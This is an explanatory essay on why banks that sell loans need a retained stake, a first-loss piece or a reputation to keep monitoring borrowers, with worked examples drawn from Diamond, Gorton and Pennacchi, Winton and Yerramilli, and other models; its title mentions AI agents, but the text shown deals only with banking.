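# Why banks that sell loans must keep a stake or a reputation, and whether AI agents that subcontract can do the same

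## Why banks sell loans and why buyers should hesitate

In a loan sale, a bank finds a borrower, agrees the terms and pays out the money, then sells the right to all or part of the repayments to another bank, an insurance company or a pension fund. US banks sold few business loans before the 1980s, but by late 1989 almost $300 billion of the loans they had sold was outstanding. Economists whose theories of banking assumed that a bank keeps its loans had to explain how such a market could exist.

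The difficulty comes from the work a bank does besides supplying money. Before it lends, it screens borrowers, trying to tell good ones from bad by reading their accounts, valuing their collateral and asking what the money is for. After it lends, it monitors them, which is costly and hard to observe but raises the chance of repayment. James, writing in 1987 as a visiting scholar at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, says monitoring involves enforcing covenants (the borrower's promises about how it will run its finances), following the borrower's financial condition and renegotiating the loan if the borrower cannot pay.

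### Why a bank watches its borrowers

In 1984 Douglas Diamond published the standard account of why savers leave this work to a bank, for which he shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, reworks the argument with a numerical example. A firm needs $1 million for a project that will return $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2. Only the firm sees which return the project produces. The money has to come from 10,000 savers with $100 each, who want an expected return of 5 percent.

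The firm could always claim the bad result and keep the difference, so savers who do not watch must threaten to shut the project down if the firm pays less than a fixed sum, which would leave everyone with nothing. They collect that sum only 80 percent of the time, so it has to be $1.3125 million to average $1.05 million (0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05). The firm therefore borrows at 31.25 percent, and one time in five the savers destroy a project worth $1 million. A lender who had watched would know that the bad result was real and would take the $1 million instead. But watching costs each saver $200, so 10,000 savers would spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $200,000.

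One bank can monitor the firms for all of them, and Diamond argues that nobody has to monitor the bank, provided that it has several loans and the banker keeps whatever remains after paying the depositors. Suppose a bank takes in $2 million and lends it to two such firms whose results are independent. It promises its depositors $2.1875 million, and they close the bank if it pays less. Monitoring affects the banker's own income only when exactly one of the two projects does badly, which has a probability of 0.32. In that case, a banker who has monitored collects $1 million from the weak firm and full payment from the strong one, pays the depositors and keeps the rest, while a banker who has not monitored loses the bank. At a loan rate of 18.875 percent, the rest comes to $1,250, so the expected gain from monitoring is 0.32 × $1,250, or $400, which is exactly the cost of monitoring two loans.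 At any lower rate the banker would not monitor.

The firms pay 18.875 percent instead of 31.25 percent. With a very large number of independent loans, the rate would fall to about 6.3 percent, though Diamond concedes that real borrowers tend to fail together.

The banker's reward for the $400 of monitoring effort comes from a claim on what the loans pay. If the banker sells both loans for cash the day after making them, any gain from monitoring goes to the buyer, while the banker still bears the $400. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Financial Intermediation and the Economy* (2022), the scientific background to the prize, explains that an outsider who bought the loans would have to pay for monitoring again and would offer less for them, so a bank cannot sell its loans at their full value.

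### What the buyer gets

Haubrich and Thomson (1993), in *The Evolving Loan Sales Market*, distinguish three kinds of sale. A novation, which is rare, transfers all of the bank's rights and duties to the buyer. An assignment gives the buyer some rights to act directly against the borrower. Most sales are participations, in which the bank keeps its contract with the borrower, continues to collect payments and examine the borrower's books, and passes the money to the buyer. The borrower often does not know about the sale.

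*Banks and Loan Sales* (Gorton and Pennacchi, 1990) describes the terms of these sales. The buyer of a participation gets a proportional claim on the cash flow from one loan, so someone who buys 70 percent receives 70 cents of every dollar the borrower pays and bears 70 percent of any shortfall. The buyer has no legal relationship with the borrower and no recourse, which is a contractual right to recover losses from the seller. The contract does not require the bank to keep a share of the loan.

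Banks have a reason to sell loans without recourse. Under the rules that James describes, a bank had to hold capital against a loan sold with recourse as if it had never sold it, and had to keep reserves against the proceeds. A guarantee would therefore reassure the buyer but cancel much of the bank's reason for selling. The accounting treatment remained similar in later years. Kramer Levin's *When Is a Loan Participation a Sale*, a law firm's note, lists the conditions of a later standard, FAS 166: proportionate ownership, equal priority among the holders and no recourse beyond standard warranties. Equal priority also rules out a first-loss piece, a retained claim that absorbs losses before the buyers' claims do.

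Standby letters of credit, another bank product of the same years, show what the buyer of a participation gives up. With a standby letter, a bank promises to pay a lender if the borrower fails to, and puts up no money unless that happens. James points out that the bank has the same incentive to watch the borrower as if it had made the loan itself. The incentive therefore comes from exposure to the loss, regardless of who supplies the funds. A bank that sells a participation without recourse no longer has that exposure on the part it sells.

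### The market of the 1980s and the reasons for selling

Gorton and Pennacchi report that outstanding sales of commercial and industrial loans rose almost elevenfold, from $26.7 billion in the second quarter of 1983 to $290.9 billion in the third quarter of 1989. (Some counts for these years are higher. Pavel and Phillis (1987), in *Why commercial banks sell loans*, give $258 billion for 1985, roughly the sum of that year's four quarterly figures.) In 1985, 80 percent of sales had maturities of 90 days or less, but by mid-1987 more than half ran for over a year. The early borrowers were well-known firms that needed little watching, but by the end of the decade less than half of the loans sold were to investment-grade borrowers. According to Haubrich and Thomson, the market then shrank to about $120 billion by the end of 1992.

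According to the leading explanation, from Pennacchi (1988) in *Loan Sales and the Cost of Bank Capital*, banks sell loans because regulation makes them expensive to hold, at least for a bank that has to compete for its deposits. Gorton and Pennacchi's assumptions about a large bank in 1987 and 1988 allow a rough calculation. To fund a $100 loan itself, the bank must put up $6 of shareholders' money and raise the other $94 from depositors. It has to set aside 3 percent of deposits as reserves that earn nothing, so it needs about $97 of deposits. At a market interest rate of 7.3 percent, these cost about $7.10 a year. Shareholders want seven percentage points more than the market rate, and the bank owes 34 percent tax on its profits before they receive any, so their $6 costs another $1.30. The total is about $8.40, whereas a buyer who wants the market rate would fund the same loan for $7.30.

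A saving of a dollar or so a year on every $100 is large compared with the seller's average margin on a sold loan, which was 15 cents in a Federal Reserve survey that James cites. Without the shareholders' premium, the estimated saving drops to about 44 cents. The same reasoning explains some of the buying. Haubrich and Thomson (1993), in *Loan Sales, Implicit Contracts, and Bank Structure*, show how a bank with plenty of cheap local deposits and too few good borrowers will invest in other banks' loans.

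Regulation cannot fully explain why banks sell loans. James notes that General Motors' finance arm, which did not have to hold bank reserves, sold more than $7 billion of loans in 1986. He also notes that many loan buyers were American banks under much the same rules as the sellers. Pavel and Phillis suggest some ordinary commercial motives. A bank may be better at making a certain kind of loan than at funding it, or it may have too many loans to one industry and want to spread its risks.

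### The puzzle

A good reason to sell is no reason to buy. The buyer's problem follows from four premises:

1. Monitoring costs the bank money.
2. The buyer cannot see whether the bank does it.
3. The reward for it, a better chance of repayment, goes to whoever holds the loan.
4. Buyers know all this.

We should therefore expect a bank that has sold the whole loan to stop monitoring, and buyers to pay only what an unmonitored loan is worth. For example, a one-year loan might repay $100 if all goes well and $40 if the borrower defaults. The chance of full repayment is 90 percent without monitoring and 95 percent with it, so the loan is worth $94 on average if unmonitored and $97 if monitored. Monitoring costs $1. A bank that keeps the loan will monitor it, because spending $1 raises the loan's value by $3, and the bank ends up with $96. If the bank sells the loan, it gets $94 from a buyer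 who expects no monitoring and saves perhaps $1 in funding costs, for a total of $95, so it does better to keep the loan.

If the bank could convince the buyer that it would keep monitoring, it would get $97, spend $1 on monitoring and save $1, ending up with $97, more than by either other route. Everyone would gain from a believable promise to monitor, but the buyer has no reason to believe it, because once the bank has the money, it is $1 better off not monitoring. The bank's 15-cent margin on the sale gives it little reason to keep the promise. Even if a default cost the bank that margin, the five-point rise in the chance of repayment from monitoring would be worth less than a cent to it.

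Gorton and Pennacchi give two reasons to think that buyers cared about monitoring. First, most of the loans sold at the time were to firms without a rating for their commercial paper (short-term debt that firms sell directly to investors), and outsiders find such firms hard to judge. Second, an investor who expected nothing from the bank would do better to lend to the firm directly, because a direct lender has rights if the firm fails and the holder of a participation has none. The second argument is stronger, though it applies only where the firm offers direct debt. The remaining question, which Gorton and Haubrich ask in *The Loan Sales Market*, is what incentive banks have to enforce covenants on loans they have sold without recourse, if they do still enforce them.

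### Hidden effort and hidden knowledge

Buyers also have to worry about adverse selection. The puzzle above is one of moral hazard, in which a party whose effort nobody can see supplies too little of it when others bear the consequences. Adverse selection arises from what the seller already knows, because a seller who knows the quality of its assets offers the worse ones first. OCC (1997), from the federal regulator of national banks, recounts a lawsuit about adverse selection. A bank had sold participations in loans it had made to a company, then refused the company further credit, and the company went bankrupt. The buyers sued, alleging that the bank had failed to disclose material facts about the company's finances when it sold. The disclosure duties they relied on apply only to securities, so they had to argue that their participations counted as securities. Haubrich and Thomson report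 that courts had generally held that loan sales do not.

Moral hazard can affect a bank's screening as well as its monitoring, so not every screening problem is one of adverse selection. A bank neglects its monitoring if it stops reading a borrower's quarterly accounts after selling the loan and so misses a broken covenant. But a bank that expects to sell a loan can also neglect its screening, and this is moral hazard too because the buyer can't see how much effort the bank made.

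Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982, is the notorious case. It had only $300 million of loans on its own books, mostly to oil and gas companies, but more than $2 billion of participations outstanding, most of them with four large banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC Said to Launch Review of Oklahoma's Penn Square Bank*. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* quotes a borrower who recalled that Penn Square lent him $2.5 million "hardly asking any questions and then sold the loan to Continental". This is only one client's account, but it suggests that Penn Square failed to check its borrowers, rather than checking them and withholding what it found.

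A buyer who thoroughly analyzes a loan independently before paying can make up for poor screening and may catch a seller who is unloading bad loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and supervises many banks, warned in an advisory it has since retired that over-reliance on lead banks had caused significant losses and contributed to bank failures. Its current advice, amended in February 2026, is that a purchasing bank's policy should require thorough independent credit and collateral analysis. Monitoring is harder to replace, because it goes on for the life of the loan and the buyer has no contract with the borrower. *Purchased Loan Participations* (FDIC, 2024) lists the inability to obtain timely information among the risks.

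Something else has to keep the seller monitoring the loan, and economists have proposed four possibilities. The bank can keep a stake, so that it loses money along with the buyer if the loan goes bad. It can offer implicit recourse, taking back bad loans even though no contract requires it to. Gorton and Haubrich, in *Loan Sales, Recourse, and Reputation*, consider whether a reputation can replace a stake, since a bank that sells loans every month risks lower prices on future sales if its reputation suffers. Or the buyer may be able to check the monitoring after all. Gorton and Pennacchi find this plausible because more than three-quarters of the buyers were themselves banks, with staff who can recognize a properly monitored loan.

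## How large a share the seller must keep

The $100 loan in the earlier example is worth $94 without monitoring and $97 with it, and monitoring costs $1. A bank that keeps part of the loan pays the whole $1 but receives only its own part of the $3 gain. If it kept a tenth of the loan, it would gain 30 cents from monitoring, so it would not monitor. If it kept a third, it would gain $1, just enough to cover the cost, and buyers who can work this out will pay the monitored price for the other two-thirds. Selling two-thirds also saves the bank about 67 cents in funding costs, so it ends up with $96.67, more than the $96 from keeping the whole loan or the $95 from selling it all.

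### The incentive constraint

Winton and Yerramilli's *Monitoring in Originate-to-Distribute Lending* gives the general condition for a loan with two possible outcomes. The bank lends 1. The borrower either repays X in full or defaults, in which case the bank recovers C from the collateral. The chance of full repayment is p without monitoring and p + Δ with it. Monitoring costs the bank m. The bank has kept a share α of the loan's cash flow and sold the rest.

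By the time the bank decides whether to monitor, it already has the buyers' money, so it compares only what its own share will bring:

- With monitoring, it expects α[(p + Δ)X + (1 − p − Δ)C] − m.
- Without monitoring, it expects α[pX + (1 − p)C].

Most of the terms cancel when we subtract the second line from the first, leaving αΔ(X − C) − m. The bank therefore monitors if

αΔ(X − C) ≥ m.

The smallest share that satisfies this incentive constraint is α = m / [Δ(X − C)], the cost of monitoring divided by the total gain from it. If the gain exceeds the cost, this fraction is below 1, and the bank can sell the rest of the loan.

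The constraint does not contain p, so a loan's riskiness does not directly affect the share the bank must keep. The share depends on how much monitoring changes the outcome and how much money depends on that outcome. Good collateral makes the loan safer, but it also reduces what a careless bank would lose, so the bank must keep more of the loan to have the same incentive to monitor.

Competition for borrowers also raises the share the bank must keep. Winton and Yerramilli assume that the bank has no rivals and can charge the borrower everything the project earns, minus what the borrower could make elsewhere. A borrower with better alternatives pays less when the project succeeds, so the bank gains less from success and must keep a larger share.

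### Two loans compared

In Winton and Yerramilli's model, the bank wants to sell the loan because it values a dollar of immediate cash at 1 + β dollars. Either it needs the cash, or holding the loan would force it to raise expensive capital.

Loan A costs 0.01 to monitor, and monitoring raises the chance of repayment from 90 to 96 percent. The borrower owes 1.15, the bank recovers 0.50 after a default, and β is 0.05. Monitoring raises the expected repayment by 0.06 × (1.15 − 0.50), or 0.039, so the bank must keep 0.01/0.039, or 25.6 percent, of the loan.

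Buyers who expect monitoring value the whole loan at 0.96 × 1.15 + 0.04 × 0.50, or 1.124. They pay 0.836 for the 74.4 percent that the bank sells, and that immediate cash is worth 0.878 to the bank. The retained share is worth another 0.288, for a total of 1.166. Subtracting 1.05 for the dollar that the bank lent, which was also immediate cash, and 0.01 for monitoring leaves a profit of about 0.106. If the bank sells the whole loan and does not monitor, buyers pay only 1.085 and its profit is about 0.089.

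Loan B differs only in its chance of repayment, which monitoring raises by 15 points, from 80 percent to 95 percent. The gain from monitoring is now 0.15 × 0.65, or 0.0975, so the required share falls to 10.3 percent.

| What the bank does | Profit on Loan A | Profit on Loan B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole loan and monitors | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| Keeps the required share and monitors | 0.106 | 0.108 |
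| Sells everything and does not monitor | 0.089 | 0.021 |
| Sells everything to buyers who can check that it monitors | 0.120 | 0.113 |

Loan B is the more dangerous loan to neglect, yet its seller can sell almost 90 percent of it. The loans that most need monitoring require smaller stakes, provided that the monitoring works. Sellers must keep large stakes in loans that are expensive to monitor or on which monitoring does little good.

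The last line of the table shows how much the bank loses because buyers do not trust it to monitor. On Loan A, keeping the share costs the bank 0.014 in forgone cash, more than the 0.010 it spends on monitoring. If immediate cash were valuable enough to put β above about 0.116, the bank would do better to sell all of Loan A and leave it unmonitored, even though monitoring would add 0.039 to the loan's value at a cost of 0.010. No plausible β would have that effect on Loan B. Keeping less than the required share would tie up cash without leading the bank to monitor, so the bank keeps either 25.6 percent of Loan A or nothing.

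*Incentives and Tranche Retention in Securitisation* (Fender and Mitchell, 2009) reports that the European Union had adopted a rule requiring lenders who package loans into securities to keep a stake of at least 5 percent, in a form chosen from a list. A proportional 5 percent stake would be too small to make the bank monitor either Loan A or Loan B. Winton and Yerramilli object to uniform rules on similar grounds, because a single figure will be more than some loans need and make no difference to others.

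### When monitoring is a matter of degree

Monitoring comes in degrees, though so far the bank has either monitored or not. A loan officer can skim the quarterly accounts, read them closely or visit the factory. Pennacchi's *Loan Sales and the Cost of Bank Capital* models loan sales with this kind of monitoring, and moral hazard limits how much the bank sells. Gorton and Pennacchi extend that model, chiefly by letting the bank add an unwritten guarantee. Without the guarantee, the model works as follows.

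The bank makes a loan of $1 and chooses how hard to monitor and what fraction b to sell. Each extra unit of monitoring costs the same amount, c, but adds less to the expected repayment than the unit before. The bank receives only 1 − b of whatever monitoring adds, so it stops at the point where

(1 − b) × (gain in expected repayment from one more unit of monitoring) = c.

This is the same incentive constraint in continuous form. The more of a loan the bank sells, the less effort it puts into the loan. Buyers foresee this and pay less, so the bank bears the cost of its weaker effort. In return, it gets cheaper funding, because buyers require only the riskless rate on average.

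Suppose the borrower promises to repay $108 on a $100 loan and internal finance costs 1.1 percentage points more than buyers' money, close to the estimate for a large bank in the late 1980s. Suppose also that a bank holding the whole loan would monitor until the expected loss from default was down to 15 cents. Gorton and Pennacchi assume that each further unit of monitoring removes the same proportion of the remaining loss. A bank with half the loan therefore stops at 30 cents, and a bank with a tenth stops at $1.50. The table compares several sales with keeping the whole loan, in rounded figures.

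| Fraction sold | Expected default loss | Funding cost saved | Value lost through weaker monitoring | Monitoring cost saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.38 | $0.71 | $0.23 | $0.14 | $0.62 |
| 70% | $0.50 | $0.83 | $0.35 | $0.18 | $0.66 |
| 80% | $0.75 | $0.94 | $0.60 | $0.24 | $0.59 |
| 90% | $1.50 | $1.05 | $1.35 | $0.35 | $0.05 |

The bank does best by selling about 70 percent of the loan. Selling 70 percent instead of 60 costs it little, but at 90 percent the damage to the loan offsets nearly all of the saving.

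Gorton and Pennacchi's algebra reduces this choice to a short approximate formula:

fraction sold ≈ (extra cost of internal finance) / (extra cost of internal finance + extra yield on the sold loan),

where both extras are measured against the riskless rate. In the example, buyers who expect to lose 50 cents require a promised yield about 0.47 points above the riskless rate, and 1.1 / (1.1 + 0.47) is 70 percent.

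When internal finance becomes more expensive, the bank saves more on each dollar of the loan it sells, so it sells more and accepts weaker monitoring. If the extra cost were only 0.44 points, the estimate that leaves out the premium for shareholders, the bank would sell about 57 percent of the same loan.

The link between the yield and the share sold is less direct. Buyers in the model are risk-neutral, so the extra yield only compensates them for the defaults they expect. A high yield therefore means that more monitoring could still prevent large losses, and the bank has more to lose by weakening its own incentive to monitor. If monitoring cost twice as much, for example, the bank would sell only about 61 percent, and buyers would want an extra 0.71 points. The bank's choice of how much to sell also determines the yield, so the formula doesn't describe a bank responding to a yield that was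 already set.

The exact formula also depends on the assumption that monitoring removes a constant proportion of the remaining loss. Behr and Lee (2005), in *Credit Risk Transfer, Real Sector Productivity, and Financial Deepening*, model the trade-off differently, with two banks in separate regions that swap parts of their loans. The swap weakens each bank's reason to monitor, but it also makes each bank less likely to fail, so depositors accept a lower interest rate. The best amount to swap depends on the cost of monitoring, the riskiness of the loans and the severity of the moral hazard, and an increase in any of these can raise or lower that amount.

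A larger difference between Gorton and Pennacchi's model and the case of Loan A is that effort in their model comes in degrees. The seller of Loan A keeps a quarter of the loan and monitors exactly as well as if it had kept everything. In their model, any sale weakens monitoring somewhat, and the bank accepts this because the cheaper funds are worth it. Even when the bank keeps a respectable share, buyers should therefore expect less monitoring than the bank gives to loans it keeps in full, and they should pay less. Both models assume that the bank cannot secretly resell the part it has kept.

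### Which part of the loan to keep

A proportional share is a wasteful way to give the bank an incentive. A bank that keeps 25.6 percent of Loan A receives 25.6 percent of the 0.50 that comes back even after a default. That part of the claim pays the same whether or not the bank monitors, so it ties up the bank's money without adding to its incentive.

Suppose instead that buyers take all of the safe 0.50 and the bank keeps 25.6 percent of the remaining 0.65. The bank then receives 0.167 if the borrower repays in full and nothing if the borrower defaults. Monitoring raises the bank's expected income by 0.06 × 0.167, or 0.01, which exactly covers the cost of monitoring. The incentive is the same as before, but the retained claim is worth 0.96 × 0.167, or about 0.16, compared with about 0.29 for the proportional share. At a β of 0.05, the cost of holding the claim falls from 0.014 to 0.008,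 and the bank's profit rises to about 0.112.

With a single loan and two outcomes, this claim on the risky part is a first-loss piece. Buyers get the first 0.983 of whatever the loan pays, and the bank gets only what is left. Banks that sold participations in the 1980s could not keep a first-loss piece because the rules on loan sales limited them to proportional claims, so Gorton and Pennacchi allow only proportional splits in their model.

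The case for first-loss pieces is more general than this example. Fender and Mitchell summarize a result that Innes published in 1990 about an entrepreneur whose hidden effort raises a firm's profit. If the entrepreneur cannot lose more than the stake, and investors must never receive less when the firm earns more, the best arrangement is for investors to hold ordinary debt and the entrepreneur to keep everything above it. A bank that keeps a first-loss piece and sells the safer claims is in the entrepreneur's position. The arrangement rewards the party who makes the effort only when results are good, and Innes had to assume that better results are stronger evidence of effort.

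That assumption can fail for a pool of loans, because all borrowers do well in a boom and many fail together in a downturn. Fender and Mitchell model such a pool to study screening, but the same difficulty affects monitoring. In their model, good borrowers always repay in normal times and occasionally default in a downturn, whereas bad borrowers sometimes default in normal times and always default in a downturn. Lenders recover nothing after a default.

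In an invented example, a bank sells a pool of 100 loans, each due to repay $1. If it screens carefully, all 100 borrowers are good, and if it is careless, five of them are bad. In a normal year, one in five bad borrowers defaults and no good ones do, so carelessness raises losses from zero to $1. In a downturn, every bad borrower and one in twenty good ones default, so losses are $5 with careful screening and $9.75 without it. Normal years and downturns are equally likely. The next table shows how much carelessness costs the bank under different stakes.

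| The bank's stake | Normal year | Downturn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first $5 of losses | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| The next $5 of losses | $0 | $4.75 | $2.38 |
| 5% of all losses | $0.05 | $0.24 | $0.14 |
| The first $10 of losses | $1.00 | $4.75 | $2.88 |

A downturn wipes out the $5 first-loss piece however carefully the bank has screened. The bank therefore ignores downturns when deciding how carefully to screen, although most of the damage from carelessness occurs in them. It would screen harder if it held the next layer up, called the mezzanine tranche. A proportional share also gives the bank a weak reason to care about downturns, but in this example the share would have to exceed 17 percent to match even the thin first-loss piece. Fender and Mitchell likewise find that a proportional share has to be quite large before it works better than both other forms.

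A downturn does not wipe out a first-loss piece of $10, so the bank bears the full cost of its carelessness, as if it had sold nothing. Fender and Mitchell find that, if screening is not too expensive, a bank holding such a piece makes the same effort as one that keeps the whole pool. So they object to thin first-loss pieces when a downturn is likely. But they also find that a bank that chooses its own stake may prefer a thin piece, or none, because a thick one reduces the cash it can raise.

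In the model in Chiesa (2008), *Optimal credit risk transfer, monitored finance, and banks*, every loan succeeds in an upturn, whether or not the bank monitors it. In a downturn, a monitored pool of loans loses some money and an unmonitored pool loses more. A moderate loss is therefore evidence of monitoring, but a bank that keeps whatever remains after paying its debts earns the most in an upturn, when its results are due to luck. Chiesa's optimal contract pays the bank as much for a well-monitored downturn as for an upturn, and nothing if losses are large enough to show that it didn't monitor. Ideally the contract would pay less for an upturn, but then the bank could forgive some of its borrowers' debts to make an upturn look like a well-monitored downturn. The contract in effect insures the bank against the losses that remain despite good monitoring, so the bank can make more loans with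 the same capital and still have reason to monitor them.

Chiesa's result relies on a pool so well diversified that its losses in a downturn show exactly whether the bank monitored. Buyers of real pools can't be sure, because a severe recession can hurt a careful bank's loans as much as a mild one hurts a careless bank's. Other models favor having the bank keep the first-loss piece. *A Shot at Regulating Securitization* also allows for risks that hit all borrowers at once, and finds that banks screen most when they keep that piece. *Skin in the Game and Moral Hazard* recommends that regulators require sellers to keep junior claims, which take losses before the rest. It recommends smaller claims where market prices already reveal more about the loans' quality.

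### When the seller gets paid

All of these stakes pay out at a single date, but mortgages last for decades, and a bank that wants cash dislikes waiting. In *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard*, Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi (2009) look for the lowest-cost contract that would make a lender screen its mortgages, without limiting themselves to shares or layers. In their model, the lender screens once, before selling, and poor screening makes every mortgage in the pool more likely to default in any given year.

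In their best contract, the lender keeps no share of the pool. Investors take the whole pool at the start and pay nothing until a fixed waiting period ends. They then make a single payment if no mortgage has defaulted, and pay nothing if any has.

Suppose each of 100 mortgages has a default rate of 0.5 percent a year if the lender has screened and 1 percent if it has not. Screening costs $50,000. The lender is paid only if no mortgage defaults during a waiting period, and the payment would be worth $225,000 today if it were certain. Over about ten months, the chance of no defaults is two in three with screening and four in nine without. The expected payment is therefore $150,000 with screening, which leaves $100,000 after the cost, and $100,000 without it. Ten months is the shortest wait at which screening is worth its cost. With a pool twice as large, defaults would reveal poor screening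 twice as fast and five months would be enough, so Hartman-Glaser and colleagues favor selling mortgages together over selling them individually. For plausible numbers, they put the wait at about a year, even though the mortgages last much longer.

A proportional share performs much worse than this contract because an impatient lender has to hold it for the life of the mortgages. For some values, no proportional share both makes the lender screen and lets investors break even. A first-loss piece comes much closer to the contract because it pays its holder early. Even so, the gap exceeded 0.12% in one unfavorable case. Hartman-Glaser and colleagues (2012) still described the timing of payments as the key incentive in the journal version of the paper.

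The single payment suits screening, which ends before the sale. It would be a poor reward for monitoring, because the lender would have no reason to watch the loans after collecting it. A first-loss piece has the same problem once defaults have used it up. Pagès (2009), in *Bank monitoring incentives and optimal CDOs*, starts from this problem and models a bank that must monitor for as long as the loans are outstanding. Pagès argues that Innes's result holds for effort made at the beginning.

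In Pagès's model, the bank faces a new incentive constraint after every default. The next default must cost the bank at least the amount it could save by not monitoring the remaining loans, divided by the number of extra defaults that would result. For example, a bank with 100 loans of $1,000 each could save $2 a year per loan, or $200 in total, by not monitoring them. If the pool has two defaults a year with monitoring and three without, there is one extra default a year, so each default must cost the bank at least $200.

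Pagès assumes that each default makes the others more likely. Suppose that after ten defaults the pool's default rate has doubled, to four a year with monitoring and six without. Neglecting the 90 remaining loans would save the bank $180 and cause two extra defaults, so a penalty of $90 per default is now enough to deter it. The bank's share of the losses thus starts high and falls as defaults mount, but stays above zero while the bank is still monitoring. Past a certain number of defaults, the pool is closed under the contract and neither side receives anything more. Closing it destroys valuable loans, but the threat makes the bank work harder beforehand. A first-loss piece is much cruder, since its holder bears the whole $1,000 of each early loss and none of the later ones.

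The taper occurs because one default makes others more likely. If defaults were independent, 90 loans would produce 1.8 defaults a year with monitoring and 2.7 without, and the constraint would again require a penalty of $200. The bank would then bear the same fraction of every loss, much as it does with an ordinary proportional share.

Gryglewicz, Mayer and Morellec (2024), in *The Dynamics of Loan Sales and Lender Incentives*, model a lender that screens a loan before making it and can monitor it for the rest of its life. Under the best contract, the lender keeps a share at the start and sells it gradually, mostly early on. The initial share has to be large because it must reward both screening and monitoring, while later shares only have to reward monitoring. With two loans, the lender keeps part of the first-loss piece and sells it down in the same way.

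When capital is expensive, the lender keeps a smaller share of the loan and sells that share faster, as Gorton and Pennacchi's formula would suggest. It may even sell the whole loan before it matures, after screening and monitoring it well. The lender's initial share is therefore a reasonable guide to its screening but a poor guide to its monitoring, which depends on the share it still holds at the time.

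Gryglewicz and colleagues also model loans that one firm screens and another monitors, as is common with mortgages. Both firms then need a stake in the same loan, and neither can hold the share the other holds. A single firm can use one stake for both jobs, so the model predicts less screening and less monitoring when the jobs are split between firms.

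## What a retained share certifies: effort or quality

A buyer who learns that a bank has kept a third of a loan could conclude that the bank now has a reason to monitor the borrower, or that the bank was willing to keep a share because it knew the loan was good. Economists have built a theory on each idea. The theories are easy to confuse because in both a larger retained share can raise the price that buyers pay, but they differ on which loans a bank will keep.

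### A share that rewards effort

*Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1997) describes three parties. A firm's owner has a project but not enough money for it. Uninformed investors have money but cannot watch the firm. A monitor, such as a bank, can watch it at a cost. The owner can run the project properly or choose one of two bad versions, which are less likely to succeed but bring the owner a private benefit. Monitoring rules out the more tempting bad version, so the owner needs a smaller reward, just enough to make avoiding the other one worthwhile.

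Suppose the project costs $100 and returns $130 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 90 percent of the time if the owner runs it properly and 60 percent of the time if the owner runs it badly. There are two ways to run it badly, one worth $15 to the owner and the other worth $9. Monitoring also costs $9, and investors want only their money back on average.

Without a monitor, the owner must receive $50 from a success to behave well (0.3 × 50 = 15). That leaves $80 for investors, which is worth $72 on average, so the owner must supply the other $28. With a monitor, the owner needs only $30 from a success, but the monitor also needs $30, because its reward times the 30-point rise in the chance of success must cover the $9 cost of monitoring. This is the last section's incentive constraint for a loan with no recovery after default. The uninformed investors get the remaining $70,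 which is worth $63 on average.

The monitor's claim is worth $27 on average, or $18 after the cost of monitoring, so competition leads monitors to pay $18 for it. Together with the investors' $63, that makes $81, which leaves $19 for the owner to put in. An owner with $20 can therefore borrow, but only if a monitor takes part.

The monitor's stake serves as certification. Once the monitor has taken it, the uninformed investors can lend their $63 directly to the firm without watching it, because they know that the monitor loses by shirking. Holmstrom and Tirole compare the monitor to a venture capitalist or a lead investment bank. The investors could instead deposit the $63 with the monitor, which would lend the whole $81, as an ordinary bank does. The two arrangements are equivalent in the model, but Hu and Varas (2022) show in *Intermediary Financing without Commitment* that they differ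 if the monitor can sell its stake later.

The monitor's incentive comes from the $30 it receives only after a success, not from the $18. A monitor that got this claim for free would work just as hard, but the owner in the example would then have to supply $37, more than without a monitor. The monitor therefore has to contribute money as well as attention, which makes monitoring scarce. Holmstrom and Tirole assume that a monitor can physically watch any number of firms, so only its capital limits how many it can certify.

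When monitoring capital is short, monitors can demand better terms. If they insisted on a claim worth twice what they put in, they would pay only $13.50 for the same $27 claim, and every owner with between $19 and $23.50 would lose funding. The poorest firms therefore lose funding first.

The scarcity depends on the assumption that all of a monitor's projects succeed or fail together, which Holmstrom and Tirole call unrealistic. Without some correlation between projects, a monitor would need no capital of its own. Diamond's banker, for example, puts up no money and relies on several independent loans.

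### A share that reveals quality

*Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (Leland and Pyle, 1977) addresses a different problem, in which an owner knows how good a project is but has every reason to exaggerate, so investors ignore what the owner says. But they can see how much of the project the owner keeps. Keeping a large share means bearing risk that the owner could have passed on to others, which is worthwhile only if the project's expected return is high. In equilibrium, investors can infer that return exactly from the share. Keeping a larger share doesn't make the owner work harder or improve the project.

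Keeping a share of a project is a convincing signal because it exposes the owner to risk, so the owner of a riskier project can keep a smaller share and be just as convincing. By Leland and Pyle's formula, an owner who had to keep half of one project would have to keep only about 38 percent of another with the same expected return and twice the variance.

Banks are more likely to be short of cash than afraid of risk. In DeMarzo and Duffie's *A Liquidity-Based Model of Security Design* (1999), the seller is indifferent to risk but values a dollar's worth of retained assets at only δ dollars of cash, where δ is less than 1. DeMarzo and Duffie deliberately leave out moral hazard, so nothing the seller does can change what the asset pays.

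The $97 and $94 loans can illustrate their model if we suppose that they are two different loans, one good and one bad, instead of the same loan with and without monitoring. The bank knows which one it has and buyers do not. Let δ be 0.99, so that keeping a loan costs the bank about 1 percent of its value. A bank with the bad loan sells all of it for $94. A bank with the good loan has to keep enough of it that a bank with the bad one would not want to do the same. If f is the value of the good loan and f₀ the value of the bad one, the fraction it can sell is

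(1 − δ)f₀ / (f − δf₀) = 0.94 / 3.94,

or 24 percent. It keeps 76 percent.

The signal works because keeping a good loan costs a bank less than keeping a bad one. If buyers offer $97, a bank that keeps a good loan has an asset worth $96.03 to it and gives up 97 cents. A bank that keeps a bad loan has an asset worth $93.06 to it and gives up $3.94. The bank with the bad loan would keep some of it to sell the rest at the higher price, but not 76 percent.

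A bank with a bad loan would be willing to keep a third of it. The bank could sell the other two-thirds for $64.67 and keep a share worth $31.02 to it, for a total of $95.69 instead of $94. A third was the share that made the bank monitor in the last section, so a stake large enough to secure effort may be much too small to prove quality.

Other outcomes are possible, including one in which banks sell good and bad loans on the same terms. DeMarzo and Duffie rule these out with a standard argument. A bank with a good loan could always keep a slightly larger share than a bank with a bad loan would find worthwhile, and buyers should conclude that the loan is good.

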